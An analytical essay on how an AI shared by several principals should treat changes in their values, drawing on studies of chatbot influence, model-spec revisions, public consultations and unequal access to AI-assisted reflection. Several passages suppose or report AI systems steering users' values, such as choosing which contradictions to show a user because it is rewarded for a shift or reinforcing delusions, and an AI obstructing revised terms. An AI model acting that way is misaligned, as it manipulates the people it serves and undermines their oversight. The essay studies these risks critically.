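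Background information about a person can narrow the range, and Kuroki shows how to use it. Suppose half the people in each group already gave money to health charities. Among these donors, 4 of 50 change with the AI and 4 of 50 without it. Among the others, 8 of 50 change with the AI and none without it. If those rates are accurate and Ada wasn't a donor, her change almost certainly needed the AI. If she was a donor, the chance that it needed the AI could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges further by using existing knowledge of which factors affect which. But dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each subgroup from which to estimate the rates.

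If an AI served hundreds of principals, one could estimate the share of changes the AI caused across the group and discount everyone's changes equally. Suppose 12 principals each ask to move 25 units, and the AI caused eight of those changes. Granting a third of each request moves 100 units in total, the same as granting only the other four requests in full. But those four principals would get about 8 units each instead of 25, which is hard to justify to any of them, and the eight whom the AI changed would get about 8 each instead of none. This method also treats every change that needed the AI as suspect, although some of the eight may have heard a good argument that nobody else had offered them.

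### When nobody is left to compare with

As more people use AI, non-users become a less useful comparison group. They may be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology, and any of these could affect how often their values change. Even people who never use AI may be influenced by it through those who do. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this influence could spread through families and friends. One person who becomes overconfident about politics after talking to an AI may lower the standard of evidence for a whole household. The paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't measure how often this happens.

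Suppose friends pass on enough of the AI's influence that 8 of the 100 non-users change instead of 4. With 12 changes among users, the AI now seems to account for as few as 4 of them. If the non-users also reach 12 changes, the AI seems to have had no effect, even though it has added 8 changes to each group. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole offices or towns to go without the AI, but they would need many of them, and people also have friends elsewhere.

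Ada and Ben have this problem on a small scale. If the AI persuades Ben to talk more often about clinics and Ben then persuades Ada, her own logs will contain no sign of the AI's influence.

A date on which the AI changed for everyone can substitute for an unexposed group. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT models. The site switched to new model versions on known dates. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in a trend on one of those dates suggests that the new model caused it. By the paper's main measure, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages bent downward at all three switches the researchers could study.

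When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis found effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They consider the evidence preliminary and don't know why variety fell. They measured what people wrote about, which can narrow without anyone's values changing, for instance if users find the new model better at certain topics.

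The order of messages within conversations can also help show whether AI contributed to a shift. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied 390,447 messages from 19 people, most of whom seem to have had delusions while using chatbots. It found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the person's next ones, even after accounting for what the person had already written. This influence faded more slowly than the person's influence on the chatbot, though its half-life was still less than one of the person's messages.

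Such evidence is stronger than a plain correlation, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused anything. Suppose Ada's sister falls ill and a clinic saves her. Ada asks the AI about clinics, it praises them, and a week later she wants to give them more money. The praise came before her change of mind and would help to predict it, but her sister's illness could explain both the conversation and the change. Another limitation is that the study concerned delusions, which are easier for a rater to recognise in a single message than a gradual change in what someone cares about.

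### Withheld exposure, baseline records and outside audits

Randomly withholding some of the AI's advice would restore the missing comparison. A company that runs the same AI for thousands of partnerships could, with their consent, pick a tenth of them at random and have the AI manage their budgets without discussing how their causes compare. Mehta and colleagues thought it would be unethical to vary a chatbot's behaviour in order to study delusions. Withholding advice on one topic is much easier to defend, though some people would miss good advice.

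With only one partnership, the company could instead choose at random which months are talkative and which are silent. This works only if the influence wears off quickly. The effects of political chats can last a month or more, so the talkative months would probably affect Ada's answers in the silent ones. If the AI's influence built up over years, her answers might hardly differ between the two kinds of month.

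A record of values from before the AI arrived takes fewer resources to collect and doesn't require anyone to go without anything, but it has to include repeated answers. Suppose the amount Ada says she would give to forests varies around her settled view with a standard deviation of 15 units. The difference between one answer before and one after has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21, so a shift of 25 units would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If she answers nine times before and nine times after, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 7. Spreading the answers over several weeks would help, because a bad day could affect every answer she gives that day. She should also write down her reasons.

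The record can show that Ada's values changed, but not why. Something other than the AI, such as an epidemic, could make everyone care more about clinics. No one can create the record afterwards, because her memory of what she used to value may have changed too. If she has already used other chatbots for years, even her earliest recorded answers may reflect their influence. The shared AI shouldn't have access to the record, since it could use her old answers to persuade her to return to her old values.

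Withholding and baselines both need someone trustworthy to run them, and the companies that own the AIs now hold most of the evidence. Anthropic researchers led the study of Claude's conversations, and a Claude model rated them. The researchers published the rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own records, but outsiders can't check it against the original conversations. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. None of this suggests that they hid anything, and the findings are hardly flattering to the company. But a company that found its AI was changing people's values in a profitable direction would have a reason not to publish.

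Outsiders have some ways to study chatbot use without the company's help. Mehta and colleagues asked people to donate their chats, but many of the donors came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the results may not apply to other users. The researchers also didn't know which model eight of the 19 donors had mostly used. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies at random, so that outsiders could run proper experiments. They still think AI companies are in the best position to run them, because the companies have more users and longer records.

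An outside auditor with access to the company's logs could also check that the company assigned people at random, rerun the ratings with a different model, and follow the same users from one conversation to the next. For Ada, she could read three years of conversations and look for details that statistics leave out, such as whether the praise always came when Ada mentioned clinics. She could report her findings to Ben without showing him anything Ada said in private. But she can only read what the company has kept, so before the AI's first conversation with either of them, Ada and Ben should agree on how long the company will store the logs and who may read them.

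## Revision in practice: how published AI targets have changed

Ada and Ben can settle their terms before the AI's first conversation, but most people who use AI find the terms already written. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their documents while people were using the models.

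Published AI targets are company documents rather than bargains between equal principals. OpenAI writes its Model Spec, sets the limits and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users give instructions within those limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can complain or switch to a competitor, but they have no vote on the text. These documents therefore can't settle whether a negotiated target should change when a principal's values change, but they show how an organisation rewrites a target that an AI is already pursuing.

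### Who may change the text

Anthropic treats Claude's constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with the document. It expects parts of its current thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong" one day, and intends to revise the constitution as its understanding improves. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments while writing the document, and will probably do so again.

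The revision clause in Claude's constitution sets no date and names nobody who must approve a change. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic at least commit to always consulting the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the writing, and to saying publicly if it overrides either. He doesn't want a requirement as strict as the US Constitution's, where an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states.

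Consulting the AI about changes to its terms seems reasonable as long as it doesn't make the decision. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct Claude's values, and for now ranks this above the rest of Claude's ethics, because training may have given a model flawed values without anyone noticing. Ada and Ben would need a similar rule, since an AI rewarded for serving the old terms has a reason to obstruct new ones.

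According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Most updates come from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy, or new capabilities and products. The company wants to be able to revise the Spec without making it "an unstable moving target".

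### What the companies changed, and why

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Fortune (2026) reported when the new version appeared. OpenAI published its first Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and a later entry copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* record five revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, six weeks to eight months apart. The table shows three of these revisions and Anthropic's rewrite.

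| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI added rules for agents, such as staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects | Its models were moving beyond chat into taking actions |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance to delusions and mania, and discouraged emotional reliance on the model | To support people's well-being |
| January 2026 | Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of its aims | Models need to understand reasons in order to judge new situations well |
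| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and retired most of its style guidance | More capable models need good judgement where their instructions run out |

These reasons are mostly about what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them. As with Ada's news about the blight, a company found that its old wording served its aims badly. None of the reasons is a change in what users want. A company can revise its text often and still miss a change in people's values, because values can change without causing an incident or coinciding with a new product.

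Readers can also dispute the company's label for a change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the retired "style" guidance had included sections on loving humanity and being curious. He doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. He also noticed that the rule on side effects had moved from the highest level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to one that users can override. If Ada and Ben's AI ever drafts a revision for them, they should read the old and new texts side by side instead of relying on the AI's summary.

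### Following a user without rewriting the text

The Spec lets a model adapt to individual users without a change to the text. OpenAI allows a model to infer a user's preferred tone from hints, but the user must explicitly ask it to depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. This requirement is meant to keep important defaults from drifting unnoticed. A shared AI could learn from Ada's reactions that she likes short reports, but it should never infer a new budget split from them.

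The October 2026 revision also covers what a model should do when it expects someone to change their mind. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model can raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but it should not act on an expected decision as if the user had already made it. OpenAI wants the model to handle the company's own instructions, including the Spec, the same way.

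So if the AI predicts that Ada will turn to clinics, it has to leave the money where it is until she decides. This seems right, although the AI could still make its prediction come true by choosing which consequences to mention to her.

### Two consultations with the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the exercise. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped participants with similar voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that had broad support in every group.

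The resulting text shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's constitution but put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each text. The two models were about equally capable and helpful, and the model trained on the public's text showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution, which was then a list of principles. Anthropic has since replaced that list.

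Keeping only what every group supports avoids the hardest part of a bargain. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither side's statement was included in the text. If Ada and Ben used the same method, "fund forests" and "fund clinics" would probably both be left out. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

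OpenAI ran its consultation in 2025 with just over 1,000 people from several countries. They ranked four answers to each question on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that judged the same answers by the Spec. The rankings mostly matched, and OpenAI used the differences to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some, postponed one that would have allowed erotica for adults, and rejected one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences. The September 2025 revision includes clarifications that OpenAI credits to this process.

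In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The public's role is therefore advisory, so a change in its views informs the company but does not oblige it to act.

### How a moral graph records gains in wisdom

The moral graph addresses whether it would be good for people to change their values, which neither consultation did. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), with funding from an OpenAI grant programme. They tried it on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice.

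Each participant first tells a chatbot how an AI should answer the question. The chatbot asks about the reasons behind that opinion until it can write a "values card", which lists what the person thinks is worth paying attention to in such a choice. Someone who begins with a slogan about abortion might end up with a card about noticing whether the girl feels free to talk to people she trusts. People with opposite slogans can arrive at similar cards, which the system merges. Participants then look at other people's cards and pick the ones they think would be wise to use in answering the girl.

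Finally, participants read short stories, written by a language model, about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another. Each story includes what the person now thinks was missing from the old value. Participants say whether the person has become wiser, or that they aren't sure. If enough of them agree that the person has, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, which applies only to that kind of situation.

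Suppose a graph has an arrow from obedience to honesty and another from honesty to compassion. An algorithm like PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, could rank the three. Each value starts with a small score and passes most of its total along its arrows. With the usual settings, obedience ends up with 18% of the total score, honesty with 34% and compassion with 47%, although nobody compared obedience with compassion directly. A value that few people start with can therefore rank highest. In the trial, values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, even though no one had declared the women experts.

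About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. The paper doesn't train a model on the graph.

Ada and Ben could use the graph to have outsiders screen changes in their values. Strangers could read about someone who cared only about forests and now cares equally about clinics, and say whether she has become wiser. But the four Adas would all get the same verdict, because the strangers would compare her old and new values without considering what caused the change. Ada would pass if the AI had flattered her into a wiser view and fail if she had reasoned carefully to an unpopular one, even though the money is hers to direct and she never promised strangers that her values would improve.

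The stories are another weakness, because a fluent account of someone outgrowing a value could make almost any change look like progress. Researchers could test for this by showing half the participants the same change in reverse, from compassion back to honesty, with an equally sympathetic explanation. If most people approved of both directions, the apparent progress would reflect the storytelling. Interviewing people by chatbot is also risky. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ten minutes with a supposedly neutral chatbot shifted people's reported priorities.

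### One round of answers

Huang and colleagues, OpenAI, and Klingefjord and colleagues each report a single round of answers. The release notes for OpenAI's four later revisions don't attribute any changes to another consultation, though the company continually collects feedback. The Collective Intelligence Project has since surveyed people in many countries in repeated rounds called Global Dialogues. These surveys can show changes in a population's opinions, but no company has to change its model in response.

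One round can't show how values evolve, and a second round with different people measures the change only imprecisely. Suppose support for a rule falls from 60% to 56% in a year. With 1,000 new people each time, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 percentage points, so the fall could be chance. If the same 1,000 people answer twice, and 8% of them drop their support while 4% take it up, the margin is only 2.1 points. Even if another 10% switch in each direction for no lasting reason, the margin is 3.5 points, still smaller than the fall.

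Researchers could also test the moral graph by returning to the same 500 participants after some years, finding those whose values had changed, and checking whether they had moved along the arrows or against them. If most had moved against the arrows, either the graph would be a poor guide to how people actually develop, or people would be getting less wise by their own earlier standards. It would be useful to ask the participants which explanation they think is right.

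### Fixed dates and a stable text

The strongest reason to review on a fixed date is that a change of values may otherwise go unnoticed. A fixed date also prevents whoever runs the process from choosing a favorable moment. Without one, a company could consult its users just after a popular release, and Ben could ask for a review in the week after a clinic saved Ada's sister.

But a developer may design a product around one of the Spec's defaults, as Ben built a clinic around Ada's promise to pay the nurses. Critics also need the text to stay the same long enough to compare it with the model's behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind the text. When two revisions come six weeks apart, as they did in autumn 2025, the company may replace a passage before it has trained any model to follow it. Every review also gives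 people who lost the last argument a chance to reopen it.

Ada and Ben could meet most of these concerns by correcting factual mistakes at any time, reviewing their values once a year, and adopting a new split only if they still want it at the following review. A year's delay would be too long for a company whose product was harming people, but it is tolerable for moving 25 units.

By the second review, the AI under review has had time to influence the people answering. Suppose the public decides in the first round that a model should never volunteer moral opinions. After five years with such a model, people may find it odd for an AI to have any, and 80% of them might endorse the rule. The company could take this as proof that the rule was a good choice, when people have merely got used to it. If the company then trains the next model on their answers, support for the rule will probably be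 even higher in the third round. The risk is greater if the model also conducts the interviews.

It is hard to tell whether the AI caused such a shift, for the same reasons as in any survey of changing values. A company could at least keep the reasons people gave in the first round and show them to everyone in the second, so that people who had forgotten why they objected could decide whether they still do. The company could also report the answers of light and heavy users separately and have outsiders conduct the interviews. People with the time and help to reflect would still be easier to recruit.

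If the second round were cancelled, the model would still influence its users under the old text, and nobody would ask them about it.

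## Unequal access to AI-assisted reflection

Some people have much better access than others to AI-assisted reflection, which means using an AI to examine, clarify or revise one's own values. It differs from persuasion because neither the AI's instructions nor its reward favours a particular answer. Suppose Ada asks an AI to collect what she has said about forests over three years and point out where she contradicts herself. If the AI chooses which contradictions to show her because it is rewarded when she starts favouring clinics over forests, it is persuading her, even if every quotation is accurate.

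Genuine moral learning and hidden persuasion can look the same to the user. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot to shift moral ratings, instructing it to act as a neutral ethics coach and make its points through questions and comparisons. Under the rating instructions in *Who's in Charge?*, a change counts as genuine moral learning if the user thinks the AI's perspective through and feels that the new view represents her values. Someone could feel that way after talking to a coach with a hidden aim, so a reviewer should also check the AI's instructions.

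Reflection with AI can also suit some people better than others. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and an AI then told them what they seemed to value and why. Participants liked seeing themselves from the outside, and 13 became convinced that AI can understand human values. But the AI overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition, compared with their own questionnaire answers. People who care most about tradition might therefore get a less accurate picture of themselves.

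Unequal access to AI-assisted reflection could lead to unequal terms in three ways. A review may record more changes among the principals who have access, those principals may find it easier to defend a change when it is screened, and they may draw other principals towards their view.

### When 160 recorded changes face 40

Suppose a forest charity and a clinic charity, with 1,000 members each, share an AI and each control half the budget. In both charities, 20% of members would change their view if they reflected with an AI's help, and nobody changes without it. But 80% of the forest charity's members have access to such help, and only 20% of the clinic charity's do. A review would then find 0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 160 changes in the forest charity and 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 in the clinic charity, although their members are equally open to change.

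This harms the clinic charity if recorded views determine how money is spent. Suppose each member directs an equal slice of her own charity's half, and everyone who changes wants her slice to go to schools. Then 160 clinic members keep funding a cause they would have abandoned on reflection, compared with 40 forest members. The clinic charity also loses out if one rule binds both charities. Suppose 200 forest members would come to favour letting the AI fund projects abroad, and 200 clinic members would come to oppose it. With equal access the changes would cancel out, but the review records a net swing of 120 in favour.

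A recorded change can also shrink a principal's share, as happened when Ada came to half-value clinics and the bargaining formula gave forests nothing. Suppose everyone who changes comes to value forests and clinics equally, each charity's score is the average of its members' scores, and the money sits idle if talks fail. If the review recorded all 200 changes in each charity, forests would get 50 of the 100 units. With 160 and 40, the formula maximises

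(16 + 0.84f) × (100 − 0.96f),

which gives forests about 43. The forest charity seems easier to satisfy, so it gets less. By the values the members would hold if they could all reflect, the forest charity's score falls from 60 to 54 and the clinic charity's rises from 60 to 66. Poor access has protected the clinic charity by hiding most of its members' sympathy for forests.

The protection disappears if each charity would spend its own half after a breakdown, because forests then stay at 50, as they did for Ada and Ben.

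The assumption that nobody changes without AI also exaggerates the gap. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans read about a disputed policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked reflective questions, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards, 13.8% of the chatbot users had switched between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of the writers and 6.4% of the video watchers. If the charities' members with AI changed at the chatbot rate and those without it changed at the video rate, the review would record about 123 changes at one charity and 79 at the other.

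### Defending a change and winning others over

An AI can help a principal answer screening questions by finding old records, organizing her reasons and preparing her for objections. Suppose 100 members of each charity change their values equally genuinely, and a screen passes 90% of those who have AI help and 60% of those who don't. If 80% of the forest members and 20% of the clinic members have help, 84 forest members pass but only 66 clinic members do. A screen that tested only for AI influence would have the opposite bias, because someone who never uses AI would have nothing to explain.

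Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that such help works. After the seven minutes, their participants discussed the policy by text in groups of three, and a language model scored the discussions for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had written answers. They also gave more sophisticated justifications than the groups that had written answers. People who can justify their views better to strangers could probably justify them better to an examiner too.

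Principals could also send AI agents to argue for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had Claude agents trade their belongings in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers using Opus earned an average of $2.68 more, and buyers using it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of those two markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents were at a disadvantage in simulated sales.

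If the same happened in talks about values, the clinic charity could get a worse deal without realizing it. But second-hand goods sell at prices that researchers can compare, and the colleagues who took part had little at stake. A dispute over whether a change in values should count is different, and a weaker agent might do well in it if its principal had good reasons.

The gap could widen further if members who change their views also persuade others. If every four members who change persuade one other person, the forest members' changes produce 40 more converts and the clinic members' changes produce 10. Nobody seems to have tested this. Li and colleagues gave everyone in a discussion the same preparation, and *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on three-person bargaining, gave all the players in a group the same type of AI help. Neither design can show what happens when only one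 person arrives prepared. She might raise the standard of the whole discussion, as Li and colleagues suggest, or the others might defer to her.

No study seems to have measured whether unequal access to AI-assisted reflection changes the weights that principals negotiate. The existing evidence covers who uses AI, who bargains better with it and how it affects a discussion, so any effect on the weights is an inference from those findings.

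### Who has access to capable models

In the United States, AI use rises with income and education. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, and *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* estimates worldwide use from anonymised data the company collects from devices.

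| Who used AI | Lower figure | Higher figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use chatbots, February 2026 | 41% on lower incomes | 66% on upper incomes | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults whose household used AI in the past two months, June 2025 | 40.2% with household incomes under $25,000 | 76.7% with $150,000 or more | USAFacts |
| The same, by education | 29.6% without a high school diploma | 55.8% with some college | USAFacts |
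| People aged 15 to 64 worldwide, first quarter of 2026 | 15.4% in the Global South | 27.5% in the Global North | Microsoft |

These gaps are smaller than the one between the two charities. With Pew's income figures instead of 80% and 20%, the review would record 132 changes for one and 82 for the other.

The gap between countries has widened from 10.6 percentage points to 12.1 since the second half of 2025, when the figures were 24.7% and 14.1%, according to an earlier report by Microsoft (2026). The ratio barely changed, since use grew by about a tenth in both groups. The differences are far larger for Claude alone. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much. Part of that difference may reflect where Claude in particular is popular.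 Language also matters. Microsoft links some of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better.

People can use AI without reflecting with it. In a Pew survey, one in ten American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support, but Pew didn't ask about examining one's values. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring reflection. It finds that 11% of conversations in Claude's chat and office products mainly produce guidance, nearly all of it personal. The company's most capable widely used models at the time, the Opus series, handled only 10% of conversations in those products, compared with 54% of sessions in its programming tool. A user who asks about her values is therefore likely to get a weaker model than a programmer does.

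Money may affect access to the best models more than access to AI in general. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports bank data suggesting that 2% to 3% of US households pay for an AI subscription. If serious reflection requires a paid model, the gap could be much wider than surveys of chatbot use suggest, though it could close quickly if a free model is good enough. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. This average doesn't show whether poorer people are catching up. Parents may also pass the habit on to their children, since *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that better-off American parents encourage their teenagers to use AI more.

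Among people who do get help, AI might narrow differences. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot group made better contributions than the video group at every level, from weakest to strongest. Written reflection improved contributions only among speakers near the top. The result was exploratory, and the researchers didn't compare participants by income or education, so it doesn't show that disadvantaged people gained most.

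The Habermas Machine offers a different kind of help. It drafts statements a divided group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks a winner by a simulated election. According to a review by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, its first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the versions revised after members' criticism gave minority views somewhat more than proportional weight. People with better access to AI-assisted reflection could still write more persuasive opinions and critiques for it to work from.

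### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for the principals to give every member the same model, instructions and amount of time before a review. This needn't be expensive, because Li and colleagues got their results with a freely available model and a seven-minute conversation. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes similar proposals for negotiating AI agents, including a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let people deal only with agents of similar ability, but suggests that an easy solution is unlikely.

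Some people will decline AI help with reflection. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that people were less interested in joining a public discussion if AI rather than people would run parts of it. Education and income didn't predict interest in taking part, but attitudes to AI did affect how much AI put people off. The survey covered only hypothetical discussions, where time and money may matter less than in real ones.

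A written exercise is a poor alternative for people who refuse AI, because participants who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who watched the video. A trained human interviewer would be better, though more expensive. Giving everyone equal access also can't remove a bias in the model. If every member talks to an AI that gives too little weight to tradition, both charities may drift in the same direction, and their matching figures would be falsely reassuring.

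Delaying the review helps if access mainly affects when people change. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, chatbot users changed their opinions more than the others before the group discussion, but by the end of the session, total opinion change was about the same in every condition. A review held before the discussion would have found a gap that later closed. But the session took about half an hour, and everyone took part in a discussion. If clinic members never get any help, they won't catch up, however long the forest members wait.

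Large groups could use sampled panels instead, though Ada and Ben are too few to sample. The charities would each draw 100 members at random, pay them for their time and give them all the same help. If 20% of each panel changed, the review would find that the charities were equally open to change, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for each. Tessler and colleagues describe political scientist James Fishkin's trade-off among political equality, wide participation and careful deliberation. A panel gives up wide participation. It also works only if the people drawn agree to come, and well-resourced groups tend to dominate consultations that demand a lot of time.

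The charities could also correct the numbers afterwards. Counting each forest member's change as a quarter of one would reduce their total from 160 to 40. Dividing by each charity's rate of access would raise both totals to 200. Both corrections assume that members without access would have changed as often, and in the same direction, as those with it. That is doubtful if they avoid AI because they already hold different views. The first correction also gives 160 people's considered opinions less weight because other people lack access. The second counts 40 clinic members as 200. If those 40 are the richest in the charity, a rule meant to help poorer members would give more weight to the views of richer ones.

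A broader objection is that this holds back the people who have thought hardest. If forest members have found a good argument that the shared AI neglects future generations, it seems perverse to ignore it until clinic members have had equal time with a chatbot. Moral progress has often started with a minority with unusual leisure or education, and waiting for everybody would have slowed it.

This is a strong objection to discounting and to long delays, but it assumes that changes made with AI are improvements. Li and colleagues do not count a change of opinion as good or bad in itself, since it might come from careful thought or from steering by the AI. The number of forest members who changed their minds is also weak evidence for their argument, especially if they all talked to the same model. The argument can be shared easily, and clinic members can judge it without having used the AI that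 produced it.

The forest charity can also act on most of what it has learned without anyone's permission. It can redirect its own half of the budget immediately, without changing what the clinic charity gets. Only a change to the shares or the common rules has to wait, and that wait can end once clinic members have been given the forest members' reasons and the same help in thinking about them.
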